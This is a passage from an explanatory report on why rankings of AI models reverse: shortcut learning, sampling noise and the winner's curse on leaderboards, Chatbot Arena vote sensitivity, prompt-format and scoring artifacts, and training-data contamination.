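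Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also ran several ready-made models that handle both images and text, without further training. For these models, the correlation on the selected subsets stayed positive, between 0.62 and 1.00. They warn against treating this as evidence of robustness, since the old and new images may have been equally unfamiliar to the models, or equally familiar. The result does suggest that a reversal found among models trained on one collection of X-rays may not apply to models trained on something else.

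### Are tests with a straight line bad tests?

Researchers have developed many training methods meant to stop models from using shortcuts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared such methods on seven datasets and found that carefully done standard training did as well as any of them. Together with the straight lines found by Miller and colleagues, this looked like evidence that shortcuts seldom do much harm.

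In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) conclude that most of the leading datasets they audited are misspecified, meaning that the shortcuts in them never fail in the way the test is supposed to examine. They derived the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on shortcuts, and showed that the straight line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the audited datasets still had the line. Stanford HAI reports that they recommend prioritizing benchmarks without it.

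This is a good argument about how to test methods for removing shortcuts. A drug trial in which nobody is ill can't show whether the drug works. It is a weaker argument about how often rankings reverse. If a dataset counts as a proper test only when the line is absent, no proper test could show that rankings carry over. When models' scores at old and new hospitals do fall on a line, a buyer there can still use that fact. The same researchers advise against choosing models on evaluations that do not reflect the intended use, and for some buyers, an evaluation that does reflect it will have a line.

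### From a shortcut to a reversal

A shortcut can reverse the order of two models only if the higher-ranked model relies on it more than the other does, the shortcut becomes less reliable in use, and the resulting loss is larger than the lead. If a second hospital's X-rays show chest tubes as often as the first's, and for the same reason, a model that relies on tubes will keep its rank.

A shortcut that every model shares can still reverse their ranking if some models rely on it more than others. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports that many kinds of vision models treat a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. Adding a transparent watermark to the ImageNet test pictures lowered models' accuracy by 10.7 points on average, but it lowered ResNet-50's by 26.7. A model with an average loss would therefore overtake ResNet-50 if it had started less than 16 points behind.

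Defenders of rankings can reply that researchers built or selected many of these cases to show the effect. Grunenwald and colleagues planted their shortcuts, Sanyal and colleagues corrupted their labels, and an algorithm picked the X-rays. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which presents a benchmark of shortcuts in models that handle images and text, acknowledges that using GPT-4o to help find examples may have biased the benchmark toward shortcuts close to that model's training data. Such studies show that reversals can happen, but not how often a buyer will encounter one.

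The Camelyon17 result is harder to dismiss, because the difference between the hospitals is real. But the pattern was clearest among models that Teney and colleagues had trained specifically to differ from each other. The studies that found straight lines were also selective, because they mostly compared models with similar training and a wide range of ability, the combination most likely to produce a line. Neither group of models is much like the few finished products that a company compares.

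### Telling the two views apart for a pair of models

As with easy and hard items, a change in the mix of cases can reverse the order of two models only if each model is better on one kind of case. If the model that leads on the test does worse than the other on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, then which model is ahead depends on how often the shortcut fails.

The film-review results are enough to calculate when the ranking reverses. In the two-cue model, the gap between a model's accuracy when the shortcut is right and when it is wrong equals the share of cases in which the shortcut determines the model's answer. That share is about 30% for standard training and 5.5% for IRM. Standard training is 14.4 points more accurate than IRM where the name is right and 9.7 points less accurate where it is wrong, so among reviews that contain a name, it stays ahead until about 60% of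 the names are misleading.

A company buying a safety system could do the same with harmless requests that name a weapon and harmful ones that don't, but it would need many of them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) warns that with only two such counterexamples, a long search may find a model that gets both right by luck. If accuracies are similar to those on the film reviews and errors are independent, a 9.7-point gap reaches twice its standard error at about 200 counterexamples.

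Someone also has to label the cases. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that methods for estimating a model's accuracy from unlabeled data worked reasonably well on ordinary subgroups but failed on those defined by strong shortcuts.

A shortcut that nobody has thought of is a harder problem. A developer with access to the training data can search for cases that contradict it. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, did this by slightly altering each training input and noting which predictions flipped, since a trained model's predictions change more easily on cases that contradict the shortcut. Giving those cases more weight in training raised accuracy on the lowest-scoring group in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, from 57.3% to 80.8%. A buyer usually has no access to the training data, and the best substitute is to test models on a labeled sample of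 the buyer's own cases. A shortcut that fails on those cases will lower a model's score even if nobody knows what the shortcut is.

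## The view that many reversals are chance

The third view is that many reversals happen by chance. A test puts one of two models first even when they are equally good, and a second test of the same kind will then reverse their order about half the time. On this view, many published rankings came about this way. The first test never established which model was better, so a later reversal can be explained without a shift or shortcut. The first two views, by contrast, assume that the original ranking was correct, at least under the conditions of the test.

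### How much luck there is in a score

The standard error of a score is the typical distance between it and the true score. For a model that solves 79% of 500 tasks, it is √(0.79 × 0.21/500), or about 1.8 points. When two models attempt the same tasks, the tasks that both solve or both fail cancel out, and only the rest affect the gap between them. If the models differ on 60 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is about √60/500, or 1.5 points. (It would be 2.6 points if each model had faced its own set of tasks, which is why careful comparisons use one set for both.)

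The table shows how often a second test of 500 similar tasks would reverse the order of two models, if the first test is the only information about them.

| Disputed tasks won by each model | Lead on the first test | Chance that a second test reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 and 29 | 0.4 points | 43% |
| 32 and 28 | 0.8 points | 36% |
| 34 and 26 | 1.6 points | 23% |
| 38 and 22 | 3.2 points | 7% |

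A difference usually counts as real when it exceeds two standard errors. The lead in the bottom row does, but it would still reverse by chance about one time in fourteen.

Language models add another kind of luck, because the same model can answer the same question differently on different runs. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions. The total variance is the sum of the two. If a model solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, its variance per task is 0.21, of which 0.17 is prediction noise and 0.04 is data noise. Its score on a single run of 500 tasks has a standard error of 2.0 points. Averaging ten runs of the same tasks reduces this to 1.1, but getting it below 0.9 requires more tasks, no matter how many runs are averaged.

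Leads on real leaderboards are often far smaller than this. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims about pairs of neighboring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the median lead was 0.17 standard errors. By the calculation used for the table, a lead of that size would reverse on a fresh test about 45% of the time. Long tests don't always help, because the leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, so the shortest ones contribute most of the chance variation in the overall score. In one group of models that Yang and Chen trained and scored on two benchmarks, a math test with 9% of the items accounted for 91% of the sampling variance.

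But models ranked next to each other are the hardest to tell apart. Kotawala, in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, checked 40 pairs on the same leaderboard and found only 11 unresolved. The case that reversals are chance is strong for models ranked close together but weak for those ranked far apart.

### The winner's curse

Suppose five models would each solve 78% of an unlimited supply of tasks. With errors of the size above, the top score among them will average about 79.3%, because the model that comes first is the one that had the most luck. On a fresh test, that model's expected score is 78% again, and it has a one in five chance of keeping first place. If it drops, it can look as if it had been tuned to the first test. Statisticians call the overestimate of the winner's score the winner's curse, and with 20 equal models it is about 2 points.

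Error bars on each score are not enough to show that the top-ranked model is the best. A 95% interval is reliable for a model chosen in advance, but less reliable for one chosen because it came first, since that model has probably had good luck. Calling it the best also means claiming that it beats every rival, and with many rivals, the small chances of error add up.

*The Leaderboard Lottery*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this on data calibrated to the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The reported winner was the best model between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The paper proposes publishing a confidence set instead of a winner, using a method called multiple comparisons with the best. The method resamples the prompts many times, with the same prompts for every model, to estimate how much the gaps between models vary by chance. It then sets a margin wide enough to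 allow for all the comparisons together and keeps every model that could still be the best within that margin. The set contains the true best model at least 95% of the time. On the six calibrated tasks, the set held between 8 and 35 models.

Such a set is a leading group, the models that cannot be distinguished from the best one with the available data. This group can be small. In *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, Zrnic and Fithian (2024) applied a different method to data from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and identified a single best model.

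### Estimating the luck on a real leaderboard

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much of a winning score is luck. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, which OpenAI said in February 2026 had lost its value as a benchmark. Their snapshot, from the same month, has 173 entries, each a model together with the software that runs it. Two entries tie for first place at 79.2%, and a third is two tasks behind. The method works as follows:

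1. Draw 268 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all 173 entries on those tasks.
3. Take the winner, and subtract its score on the full 500 tasks from its score on the 268.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the results.
5. Multiply the average by √(268/500), or 0.73, because a larger test leaves less room for luck.

The answer is 0.90 points, so the adjusted score of the two leaders is 78.3%.

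Each sample has fewer than 500 tasks because the small gaps at the top of the list may themselves be due to luck. Using full-sized samples would mean assuming those gaps are real, and so underestimating how easily the order could have been different. Smaller samples add enough random variation to obscure the small gaps but not the large ones.

The same 5,000 rankings show how secure each place is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval that covers at least 80% of its ranks. For both leaders, this interval runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues then build tiers from the top down, adding entries as long as all the intervals in the tier share at least one rank. The leading tier has 13 entries, any of which could plausibly be sixth. With 95% intervals, it has 24.

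They did the same for 13 other benchmarks and found more than one model in the leading tier on 12 of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Winner's inflation, in points | Models in the leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2, airline customer service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
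| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |
| Tau2, telecom customer service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues checked the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half, picking the winner on one half and rescoring it on the other. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. Making a test long enough to halve the inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

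In 2025, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Any of those seven could have been luck, but not necessarily all of them, because the previous record holder's score was probably inflated by luck too, and the new leader still had to beat it. Models in a shared tier may also differ, even though the test cannot separate them.

These figures leave out one source of chance, the variation between runs. Xu and colleagues could not measure it because they worked from one published set of results per model.

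### Rankings that depend on a few votes

Chatbot Arena users see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and pick the better one. The site then uses the Bradley–Terry model to give each AI model a skill score θ, chosen so that 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)) is as close as possible to the chance of model i beating model j.

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the votes with the most influence on the gap between the top two models, removed them and recalculated the scores. Removing 2 of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In both of those votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Chatbot Arena also publishes a more cautious ranking in which models with overlapping confidence intervals can share a place. Changing the top of that ranking required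 removing 29 votes.

Removing the votes that most favor the leader tests a worst case, which differs from sampling noise. Suppose two models have a million votes between them and one leads by three standard errors. Chance is very unlikely to explain that lead, but it amounts to only 3,000 votes, so removing 3,000 of the leader's wins, or 0.3% of all votes, would erase it. The share to remove is about z/√n, where z is the lead in standard errors and n is the number of votes, so it shrinks as n grows even if z stays the same. The same problem occurs in basketball, where removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team by Huang and colleagues' method.

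Removing votes at random is a better test of the role of chance. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, the leader stayed first in 77 of 100 trials. Removing a random 1% moves the gap between two models by only about a tenth of its standard error. Since that was enough to change the leader in 23% of trials, the lead must have been less than a tenth of a standard error, and a new set of votes of the same size would reverse it nearly half the time. On the other leaderboards they tested, the leader stayed first in every random trial. One of these was MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. Even in the worst case, changing its leader required removing 92 of its 3,355 human votes.

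Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also tested how many changes it takes for the lower model to overtake the higher one by enough that their confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average as simply swapping their ranks. For example, they had to remove 2 votes to swap the models ranked 22nd and 23rd on Chatbot Arena, but 19 to separate the intervals, which they calculated with a simplified formula. Random changes of up to 30 votes hardly moved Kendall's tau.

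The choice of voters can also affect a ranking. In *Whose Gold?*, crowd workers and experts ranked six models in the same order, but their individual judgments sometimes differed. On items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers, the groups still picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. These disagreements mostly canceled out in the averages, but one pair of models was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. If the models were evenly spread over the same range of scores, the chance of at least one change in the order would be 28% with 6 models, 86% with 10 and more than 99.9% with 20. Learning that the order changed somewhere on a long leaderboard therefore provides almost no information. Not all of these changes would be due to chance, however, since experts and crowd workers may want different things from an answer.

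### Publishing the best of many attempts

A developer can increase the winner's curse by testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some developers do this privately. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. One model then appeared on the public leaderboard in second place.

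To see what luck alone could do, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, Aya-Vision-8B, under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap is unsurprising. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score more than 20 points too high on average. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes Aya-Vision and competes on the leaderboard.)

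In practice the versions differ, and choosing the best one is partly good engineering. When Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The higher-scoring version may have been luckier, better, or better suited to the people who vote on Chatbot Arena. A retest with the same kind of voters would remove a lead that came from luck but not one that came from suiting those voters, which might still disappear with different users.

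On a fixed test, related versions of a model tend to miss the same questions, which limits how much a developer can gain by luck. Yang and Chen calculated that 27 related versions give a developer about as many chances at a lucky score as 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. Since outsiders don't know how many versions a developer tried, they asked how many it would take to explain a published lead by chance. The top claim on the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a lead of 2.6 standard errors, would lose its statistical support if the developer had tried 20 moderately similar models. A lead of 3.0 standard errors on the leaderboard's second version would keep its support if the developer had tried 27. Yang and Chen do not claim that either developer did this.

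### Secure leads that still reverse

Resampling the items on a test shows how the ranking might have differed with other items of the same kind, but not with items of a different kind. In the example with easy and hard items, model A beat model B by 88 to 86 when 80% of the items were easy. If that test had 10,000 items and the models differed on 12% of them, A's lead would be nearly six standard errors, and practically every resample would put A first. But B would still score 2.5 points higher for a customer if half of their requests were hard.

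Resampling whole topics instead of single items partly addresses this. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini analyzed MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and found that the order of models varies substantially between subjects. An interval that ignores this variation will be too narrow for a buyer whose subject could be any of the 57. When Yang and Chen resampled MMLU by subject, one of the three claims that had passed their basic test no longer did. But resampling MMLU cannot show how models would rank in a subject the exam leaves out, or with patients who describe their symptoms over several messages.

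Chance also can't explain the largest reversals. It swaps models that are nearly tied, so a buyer who picks the worse one loses little. Standard training went from 5.6 points ahead of its rival to 55.5 points behind on the book reviews with planted words, and chance accounts for very little of that change.

### Telling a real reversal from chance

*Auditing Semantic and Relational Reliability in Open-Vocabulary Human-Object Interaction Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of scoring image-recognition systems, counts a reversal only if the evidence supports one system under the first method and the other system under the second. Under this rule, it is not enough for two models to swap places, or even for the gap between them to change by more than chance would allow. The table applies the rule to two models whose gap has a standard error of 1.5 points in each condition. A gap needs to be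 about 3 points to count as real, and a change in the gap, which includes the error from both conditions, needs to be about 4.3.

| A's lead on the test | A's lead in new conditions | What the results establish |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | +4 | The conditions matter, but A is better in both |
| +2 | −1 | Nothing |
| +2 | −5 | B is better in the new conditions, but may have been better all along |
| +5 | −4 | A real reversal |

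The third and fourth rows are equally useful to a buyer, because B is the better choice in both. But a researcher measuring how often rankings reverse would overestimate the rate by counting the third row as a reversal.

The best way to separate the two causes is to test the models under each set of conditions with repeated runs and fresh samples of items. How often models swap ranks under the same conditions shows how much reordering chance produces, and only swaps beyond that rate need another explanation.

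*RankShift* (2026) used a similar baseline for 16 models that convert documents into text. It compared several procedures for matching a model's output to the correct text before scoring it. Between procedures of the same type, a pair of models swapped places on a given page about 17% of the time, which the study treats as ordinary noise. The rate was higher only between procedures of different types. RolmOCR moved up eleven places between two such procedures, and another model fell eight.

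Researchers who remove questions from a test need a different baseline, because shortening a test reorders models whichever questions are removed. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) examines reversals between models that score within a point of each other when a test keeps only questions that favor no model family. It compares the number of reversals with the number on random selections of questions matched for length, topic and difficulty.

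A lead can also be large enough to survive both a changed mix and random variation between runs. Sun and colleagues extended their limit on the effect of a changed mix to scores estimated from a limited number of runs. The order is then safe if the lead exceeds the largest reduction the new mix could cause plus an allowance for random variation.

Proving a small reversal takes many tasks. If two models differ on 12% of tasks and the true gap is 2 points, an evaluator needs about 2,400 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it, and has to run them again under the second set of conditions. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 380 tasks. Kotawala warns that a common shortcut for calculating these numbers, built into widely used software, gives only half the number of tasks a close comparison needs.

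## Does a change of prompt format change the order?

Changing the prompt format can reverse a ranking of models even when the questions stay the same. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) report an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Changing the option labels from letters ("A:") to numbers ("(1)") completely reversed the order of four open models. This matters because a company that adopts a model rarely keeps the prompt used in the test. It writes its own instructions, labels the options differently or asks for answers in another layout.

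Researchers disagree about why this happens. Some models may answer better when the options have letters. If so, a buyer's own prompt may favor a different model from the one that won the test. Or their answers may have been equally good with both kinds of label, and the marking software misread some of them, in which case only the test needs fixing.

### Early evidence

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar et al., 2023) found that the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 points between prompt formats that varied only in details such as capital letters, spacing and the way options were numbered. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi et al., 2024) found that paraphrasing the instructions for 39 tasks could reverse the order of models. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani et al., 2024) found that reordering the answer options,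 relabelling them and changing the method of reading off a model's choice moved models by up to eight places in the ranking.

A 76-point swing does not in itself show that the order changes. A model's score with a given template (the fixed text around each question) has four parts:

score = model's ability + template's effect on all models + template's effect on this model + luck

The second part cancels when two models are compared, as the offset does in the probit line, so only the last two parts can reverse the models' order. Alzahrani's study also provided some evidence that scoring might be the cause, because one of the changes that moved models in the rankings was a change in scoring.

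### How a scorer can mark a right answer wrong

Many multiple-choice tests use likelihood scoring, in which the scorer compares the probability the model gives each option as the next piece of text and records the most probable option as the model's answer. The model never writes an answer itself. This method can fail when the template calls for an answer that starts with something other than the option. One template used by Hua and colleagues asks for the answer in the form "I have chosen option [choice]". Suppose a model would correctly write "I have chosen option B", and gives a probability of 95% to starting with "I", 2% to "A" and 1% to "B". A scorer that compares only the letters will record A.

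Other scoring methods have the model write an answer and then compare its text with a reference answer. NarrativeQA, a set of questions about long stories, is usually scored with F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the reference with the share of the reference's words that the model used. If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", one word out of two matches, so the answer scores 0.5 out of 1.

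The alternative is to give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the response, and have it judge whether the two answers mean the same thing.

### The same models with a better scorer

Hua and colleagues compared these methods on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial ones, using six benchmarks with 12 templates each. For every pair of templates, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the two model rankings, then averaged the correlations. "Rule" in the table means likelihood scoring for the first three benchmarks and text matching for the next two.

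| Benchmark | Rule | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

On ARC-Challenge, the scoring method was clearly the main problem. Under likelihood scoring, Gemma 2, an open model, scored between 25% and 90% depending on the template. Guessing among four options would get 25%. When a judge scored its answers, the model averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point across templates.

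Most of the instability that remained on ARC-Challenge probably came from Ministral and Llama 3.1, which had similar scores. Ministral averaged 83.5% and Llama averaged 82.6%, and each varied by about one point between templates. If those variations were independent and followed a bell curve, Llama would score higher on about 27% of templates, and two randomly chosen templates would rank the two models differently 39% of the time. Swapping two neighbors among four models lowers the correlation between rankings from 1 to 0.8, so the average correlation would be about 0.92, which is what Hua and colleagues found. Gemma led the other open models by more than four points, so they were unlikely to overtake it.

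On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the order changed much more. The correlation among four models was 0.50, lower than the 0.6 that would result from swapping first with second and third with fourth. The correlation rises to 0.90 with all seven models, but partly because they range more widely in ability, so the 0.50 is more relevant to a buyer choosing among similar models.

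A judge isn't always necessary for stable rankings. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the scorer used algebra software to recognize equivalent answers, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. But the MATH templates also varied less. Only eight of the 12 had distinct wording, mostly variations such as "Problem" and "Task", and the rest differed only in their worked examples. The small differences between templates may therefore explain part of the high correlation, along with the careful scoring.

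Poor scoring can also lower one model's results more than another's. Hua and colleagues tested two older models, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Mistral led by an average of 24 points with rule-based scoring but by only 7 with a judge, because the judge raised Llama's average by 19 points and Mistral's by less than 2. Averaging over many templates would not have corrected this, since rule-based scoring put Llama at a disadvantage throughout. If the two models had been closer, the choice of scoring method could have reversed their order.

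The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, was also one of the seven models under test. Repeating the ARC-Challenge analysis with GPT-4o-mini as judge gave the same order of average scores. The variation in Gemini's score fell from 2.0 points to 0.5, so some of the earlier variation came from the first judge.

### Answers that really do change

Three students checked the judge by marking one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates, and they mostly agreed with the judge. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have little effect on whether an answer is right, but the students' marks only partly support this. The model was consistently right or consistently wrong on 86% of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52% of the GPQA questions. On nearly half of the GPQA questions, it answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others,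 and no scorer can remove that variation.

Even so, a model's score may change between templates by chance, not because one wording suits it better. Hua and colleagues always took the most probable next word, so that repeating a prompt would give the same answer. On a hard question, where two options are almost equally probable, any small change to the prompt can switch the model's answer. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If half of them were coin tosses for a model, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between templates, which is enough to reorder models a few points apart.

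SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, leaves a similar doubt. The templates only added instructions such as "Channel your inner detective", and a judge scored the answers, but the correlation between rankings was only 0.81, even among models with a wide range of ability. Moving one of the seven models three places would have about the same effect.

Rankings on open-ended tasks may be more sensitive to prompt wording. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe alien creatures and scores how far the creatures depart from familiar animals. Its ranking held only partly when the prompt was reworded. The three judge models agreed closely on the overall score, so disagreement between judges is unlikely to be the main reason for the change.

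### Rewording the questions

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had a language model reword the questions themselves. One version replaced words with synonyms, and another rearranged sentences, for example by making an active sentence passive. They then tested 23 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; SQuAD, where models find answers in a passage; and AMEGA, a set of clinical cases scored out of 50. The last column below is calculated from Kendall's tau.

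| Benchmark | Change | Average fall in score | Kendall's tau | Pairs that swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Synonyms | 7.7 points | 0.98 | 1% |
| MMLU | Sentence structure | 1.6 points | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| SQuAD | Synonyms | 3.4 points (F1) | 0.93 | 3.5% |
| SQuAD | Sentence structure | 2.7 points (F1) | 0.87 | 6.5% |
| AMEGA | Synonyms | 1.25 points | 0.89 | 5.5% |
| AMEGA | Sentence structure | 0.54 points | 0.87 | 6.5% |

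At least 93% of model pairs kept their order in every case, so Kostić and colleagues are harsh to call leaderboards "brittle". Scores fell most on MMLU with synonyms, but the order barely changed there.

Most changes in rank were among models whose scores were already close. GPT-4.1 Nano fell from eighth to 12th on SQuAD when synonyms replaced the original words. The four models that passed it had all started within half a point of it on a measure of how similar an answer's meaning is to the reference answer. Scores on AMEGA are also close together, with 15 of the 23 models within a six-point range.

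The top-ranked model stayed first on MMLU and AMEGA under both kinds of change. On SQuAD, the result depends on the scoring. When only exact matches counted, Mistral Large led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 87.0% to 86.6% on the original questions, but Gemini led by 83.7% to 83.2% on the version with synonyms. Under F1, which gives credit for partial matches, Gemini led on both versions.

These results may look milder than those of Hua and colleagues partly because Kostić and colleagues altered each question separately. A change that happened to help one model on one question could be offset by changes to other questions. A template is the same for every question, so its effect does not average out over a longer test.

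The synonyms probably also changed the meaning. In an example from the paper, an MMLU question asks which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option was "Hierarchy of needs", the name of Maslow's theory, but the new version replaces it with "Ladder of necessities", which isn't the name of anything. Among the wrong options, "Expectancy-value", also the name of a theory, became "Anticipation-benefit". The language model made these changes even though its instructions were to leave specialist terms alone.

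Damaged questions could explain much of the 7.7-point fall. If the synonyms had reduced one question in six to guesswork, GPT-OSS-120B, which scored 86% on the original MMLU, would have lost about 10 points, and Gemma 3 1B, which scored 39%, would have lost about 2. Their actual losses were 9.7 and 2.7. Several models in the middle lost more than this predicts, so damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The paper concludes that larger models are less robust on MMLU, but damaged questions would also lower their scores more, because a small model that is close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose.

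Changing the sentence structure avoids this problem because it keeps the words. It lowered MMLU scores by only 1.6 points, but reordered more pairs of models on SQuAD than substituting synonyms did. The order is therefore somewhat sensitive even to changes that probably preserve meaning.

### When the format is part of the job

A judge that ignores format misses failures that matter to some buyers. If a template asks for "Option B" and the model replies "the second one", the judge will accept the answer, but a buyer's software may reject it or crash. Rule-based scoring detects a real failure for that buyer if it applies the same rule as their software.

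In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) also scored by rule, but their reason was that anyone can check a rule. They gave 13 models various system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. In some prompts they asked for only the option letter, and in others for brevity or careful checking. Averaged over three multiple-choice tests, each model's score had a standard deviation of between 0.63 and 2.63 points across the prompts. No prompt was much harder than the rest for all models, so the variation came from effects on particular models or from luck.

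Variation of that size changes the order only of models with close scores. The leader, Seed-1.6, averaged 81.9%, against 80.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the two models' scores varied independently and followed bell curves, Gemini would score higher on about 11% of prompts. The fourth and fifth models were half a point apart and, under the same assumptions, would swap places on about 44%. The third model was nine points behind the second, and no prompt of this kind is likely to close that gap.

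### Right once and right every time

All of these studies measure whether a model's average score changes with the wording. A buyer who needs dependable answers may care more about how often a model gets a question right in every version. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four, with a seed question and three variants. To pass a family, a model has to answer all four prompts correctly four times each, 16 answers in all.

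This kind of scoring can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X answers every prompt correctly 96% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, while model Y always passes 95% of families and always fails the rest. X scores higher on a single try, 96% to 95%. But X gets 16 answers in a row right only 52% of the time, so Y leads by 43 points on the stricter measure.

The leading models kept their order. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives single-try scores of 97.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 97.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 96.8% for Gemini 4 Neon. On the strict measure, Astra scored 92.4%, and *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports the three models in the same order. If Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have passed only about 70% of families, so its failures must have been concentrated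 in a few of them.

Three of the 18 models are too few to show that the order generally holds. Kelly and colleagues found that the top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but between 80.5% and 92.4% on the strict measure. A buyer who needs consistency therefore has much more to gain from choosing well than the single-try scores suggest. With 136 families, a strict score near the top has a standard error of two to three points, so small differences between closely ranked models may be due to luck.

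The choice of questions could also have affected the order. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The exam may therefore contain more questions that Google and Anthropic models tend to get wrong.

### Separating wording from luck

Better scoring removes most of the changes in ranking on easy multiple-choice questions, and with sound scoring, very few large leads depend on the prompt template. Nearly tied models still swap places, especially on hard questions. It remains unclear whether this happens because different wordings suit different models or because any change to the prompt changes their low-confidence answers.

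An experiment could tell these explanations apart by running each template several times with some randomness in the models' answers. It would need perhaps ten models of similar ability and a dozen templates that leave the questions intact. A strict rule and a judge would each score every answer, and people would score a sample. Swaps in the models' order between runs of the same template would show how often luck alone changes the ranking. If models swap more often between templates than between runs under all three scoring methods, they differ in which wordings suit them. If the extra swaps appear only under the strict rule, either the rule is faulty or the models failed to follow the requested format, and reading the rejected answers would show which.

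The existing studies each did part of this. Hua and colleagues compared ways of scoring but took one fixed answer per prompt. Kelly and colleagues repeated every prompt, but according to Faisal, their variants can change the objects or layout as well as the wording. A model may therefore fail a variant because the task is harder rather than because the wording is different.

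## Does the order last over time?

Any ranking of AI models goes out of date as developers release new models. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of language models' abilities, for about a year after March 2023. According to the research group Epoch AI, the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A reversal happens when two models already in the ranking swap places, so a newcomer taking first place doesn't count as one. A company that chose model A over model B last spring wants to know whether A is still better.

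Four changes could make B the better choice, or make it look better. Testers may write new questions, which reorders the models if only some of them had seen the old questions in training. Users may ask for different things, which favors the model that is better at the requests becoming more common. A provider may change a model without changing its name. Developers may also tune their models to a well-known test, which raises their scores on that test more than it improves the models elsewhere.

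### Contamination and fresh copies

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve a share a of the items unaided and has memorized the answers to a random share c. Its score is a + c(1 − a), because memorizing helps only on items it would have missed. If two models have memorized the same share, the better one still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The order can reverse only if they have memorized different shares. For example, a model that can solve 75% of the items unaided and has memorized 20% of the answers scores 80%. It beats an uncontaminated model that scores 78%, but would lose to it by 3 points on new questions.

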